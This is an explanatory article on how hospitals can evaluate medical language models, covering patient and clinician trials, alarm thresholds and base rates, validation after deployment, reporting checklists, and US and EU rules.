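Bean and colleagues checked whether a benchmark would have predicted their result. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, with five solved examples in the prompt. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores. McKinney and colleagues advise validating simulated users separately before relying on them, and this result supports that advice.

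All three models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases in which the patient reveals the facts gradually. At each point the model has to recommend what the patient should do now, and sometimes the right action is to ask for more information. Even with a short prompt explaining the task, only 33.5% of replies asked for more information when they should have. The prompt improved ten of the 11 models, but their average F1 over the four possible actions still ranged from 46.9% to 63.4%. GPT-5.5 sorted the free-text replies into those four actions, so some of the errors may come from that sorting.

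Doctors ask such questions when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A vignette already contains that history, so the model doesn't have to ask for it.

Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. He cites Bean's study and the ChatGPT Health triage test. Bean's study supports him on diagnosis, because people who used their usual sources did better than those who used chatbots. It supports him less on triage, because people chose the wrong action more than half the time with or without a chatbot.

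### Clinicians with a model's help

Trials with clinicians also give mixed results, and the best-known ones used GPT-4. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues, in *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The median score on written cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

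A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, ran from November 2023 to April 2024. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about how they would manage five patients. Physicians using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

Physicians may leave much of a model's ability unused. The medical reference service epocrates reports median scores on management cases of 34% for physicians with conventional resources, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 89% for a newer reasoning model alone. But part of the gap between 41% and 89% is due to the difference between the two models, and scoring rubrics favour a model's longer answers.

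Some later studies found larger gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with ChatGPT-4o made the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students had the most to gain because they knew little rheumatology. Most of these trials used written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians instead received suggestions during a simulated consultation, while they were still gathering information. The paper argues that such a tool's value may depend on how its suggestions fit into physicians' reasoning as well as on the model's ability. It also reports a sign of overreliance.

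*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that diagnostic accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among 27 mid-career physicians after they read suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 58.7% to 83.3% among 15 senior physicians. The study had no control group, and seeing the same 40 cases twice may explain some of the gain. How a model presents its advice may also matter. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

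Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the trials published up to June 2025. Clinicians with a model scored 4.88 points higher than clinicians alone (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). But this average comes from two studies, and the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from −31.65 to 41.42. Three studies of working time found no overall difference. Models improved the quality of clinical notes, but about 26% to 36% of the notes had factual errors. A hospital can learn more from a single trial similar to its planned use than from the pooled average.

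### Two trials in working clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi from April to July 2025. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the electronic record with or without GPT-4o, which read what the officer typed and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice. (The prompt included solved examples, so this was few-shot use.)

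The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the model and the adjusted odds were lower, presumably because the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

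Six physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the physicians judged the officers' response justified in 28.4%. Testing the advice alone would have given the system a score above 90% without showing that officers often didn't follow it fully, which may explain why the system helped so little.

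The reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had access to the model. This is weaker evidence of better care than it seems, because the officers could copy the model's text into the record.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in China of a chatbot built on a small GPT-4 model. The chatbot questioned patients before they saw a specialist and wrote the specialist a report. Among 2,069 patients, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used the chatbot alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists rated the chatbot's reports far above the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial measured time and satisfaction, not whether patients got better.

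In simulations before the trial, the version that Tao and colleagues designed with patients, nurses and doctors did better than the same model with further fine-tuning on local medical conversations. They had worried that a model would learn the shortcuts of hurried doctors from such conversations, which is plausible given consultations of about four minutes.

### One emergency in a hundred callers

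Suppose the hospital wants a model to listen to a telephone advice line and flag emergencies. On a test set it has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and half of the test cases are emergencies. On the real line, only one caller in a hundred has an emergency. The next table assumes 10,000 cases in each setting and the same sensitivity and specificity:

| | Test set, 50% emergencies | Advice line, 1% emergencies |
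|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Emergencies missed | 250 | 5 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 9% |

The general formula, with p as the share of callers who have an emergency, is:

> share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

An alarm that is right 9% of the time may still be worth having, because a case that triggers it is almost nine times as likely as the average case to be an emergency. But at five minutes each, 1,085 alarms would take a nurse about 90 hours, and nurses who find that ten alarms in eleven are false may start to ignore them.

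### How the cost of a miss sets the threshold

If the model gives calibrated probabilities, the hospital can choose how high the probability must be before it raises an alarm. Suppose a missed emergency is r times as bad as a false alarm. Raising an alarm is then the better choice when:

> probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is about 2% if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" applies a threshold that nobody at the hospital chose.

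Suppose that raising the threshold changes the model's sensitivity to 80% and its specificity to 98%. It then misses 20 emergencies instead of five but raises 198 false alarms instead of 990. Suppose also that the nurses who now answer the calls catch 85% of emergencies and wrongly escalate 4% of other callers. The table gives the total harm for 10,000 callers, counting each false alarm as 1:

| | Miss is 20 times as bad | 50 times | 100 times |
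|---|---|---|---|
| Model, low threshold | 1,090 | 1,240 | 1,490 |
| Model, high threshold | 598 | 1,198 | 2,198 |
| Nurses | 696 | 1,146 | 1,896 |
| No alarms at all | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Each of the first three options is best in one column. The scores are the same throughout, so the choice depends on how bad the hospital considers a miss. Decision curve analysis, which McKinney and colleagues recommend when an output leads directly to a clinical action, makes this comparison across a range of thresholds. It normally compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one, but the hospital should also include its current practice.

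Ordinary accuracy hides the trade-off between misses and false alarms because it counts them equally. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, ten times each. Taking the least urgent of several answers raised accuracy by 4 points, presumably because the models tended to recommend too much care. A hospital that used this rule for emergencies would miss more of them in exchange for higher accuracy.

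False alarms also cost money. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Caution does not guarantee safety, either. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models recommend unnecessary care, miss care that patients need, and change their advice in response to medically irrelevant changes in wording.

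The nurses' figures are invented, but the hospital can measure the real ones by having nurses and the model assess the same calls. The right comparison may also depend on the time of day. If no one answers the line at night, the alternative to the model is callers deciding for themselves, and only about 43% of the people in Bean's study chose the right action.

### What to validate for each kind of model

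The hospital has to validate the whole configuration, because each part of it can change the answers. In the Kenyan clinics, that meant a particular release of GPT-4o, a temperature of 0.1, a limit of 1,024 output tokens, an output schema, and a prompt with solved examples and definitions of each colour. The hospital would add the script that reads the answer and the threshold for an alarm. Some of the work differs between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one:

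| | Prompted model behind an API | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| What to fix and record | Snapshot, prompt, settings, tools, script, threshold | The same, plus the base model, adapter and training data |
| Local labelled cases | Hundreds, to choose a prompt, recalibrate and test | Often thousands for training, plus later cases for testing |
| Subgroups | Score each one | Also count how many of its cases were in the training set |
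| Use at another hospital | Test again on that hospital's cases | The same, with more reason to expect a drop |
| Likely cause of a change | The provider retires the model or alters its software | New templates, coding habits or patients |
| After a model change | Rerun the saved test cases | Train again, then rerun the tests |

An average score can hide poor performance in one group, so McKinney and colleagues recommend planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity. These analyses are less certain when a group is small. If the test includes 12 children with emergencies and the model flags all 12, it could still miss up to 22% of such children.

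The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live calls but nobody sees its output. This tests the setup on the callers, noise and missing information of the real service without risk to anyone. It takes time because the hospital needs about 10,000 calls to collect 100 emergencies. If the model catches 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still runs from about 89% to 98%. The hospital also has to find out what happened to the callers the model didn't flag, or it won't know which emergencies the model missed.

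Staff may not act on the alarms, just as the officers in Kenya often disregarded good advice. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond, but a randomised comparison can, for example by giving alarms to some nurses and not to others.

After launch, false alarms are much easier to monitor than misses. If the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 12%, the line will have about 200 more alarms per 10,000 calls, which is easy to notice. If misses double from five to ten, the change could be chance, because a count of ten or more would occur about 3% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Monitoring therefore has to include regular checks of calls without alarms. It should also cover faults in the surrounding software. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the model.

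When the provider retires a snapshot, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and read those where the results differ, because a new model with a higher average score may fail on cases the old one handled. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, propose classifying each error by type, comparing successive versions in this way and then grading how much harm the errors could do. A new model usually also needs a new threshold, because its probabilities may run higher or lower than the old model's.

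### What reporting guidelines ask for

Two checklists from 2025 list what researchers should publish so that others can judge a test. One of them, TRIPOD-LLM, covers language models in healthcare generally, and McKinney and colleagues recommend using it while designing a study. Researchers using it should report the model's name, version and training cut-off, how they developed their prompts, settings such as temperature and maximum length, and any fine-tuning they did.

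CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under CHART, researchers should report whether the chatbot uses a base model or a tuned one, who wrote the prompts and how, and the full text of the prompts. They should also report when and where they ran their queries, how they accessed the chatbot and whether each prompt went into a new conversation.

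A hospital can use both lists to find weaknesses in a supplier's evidence. The lists don't certify a model, because a study can satisfy every item and still have tested the wrong patients.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Regulators look mainly at what a product is for, so a product built on a general model is not exempt. In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating patients is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need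 not rely mainly on the software.

A model that flags calls for a nurse might meet these conditions if it shows its reasons, but one that advises callers directly does not, because callers are not health professionals. The maker of a model that advises callers would usually need the FDA's authorisation, depending on the risk. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for specified changes in advance, which could help a maker whose base model will soon be retired.

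The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body has to assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. Hospitals that make devices only for their own patients can avoid some of these requirements under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs.

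The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It treats any medical device that needs an independent assessment as high-risk, and separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a hospital needs to check which date applies to its system. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general models to give documentation to companies that build on those models.
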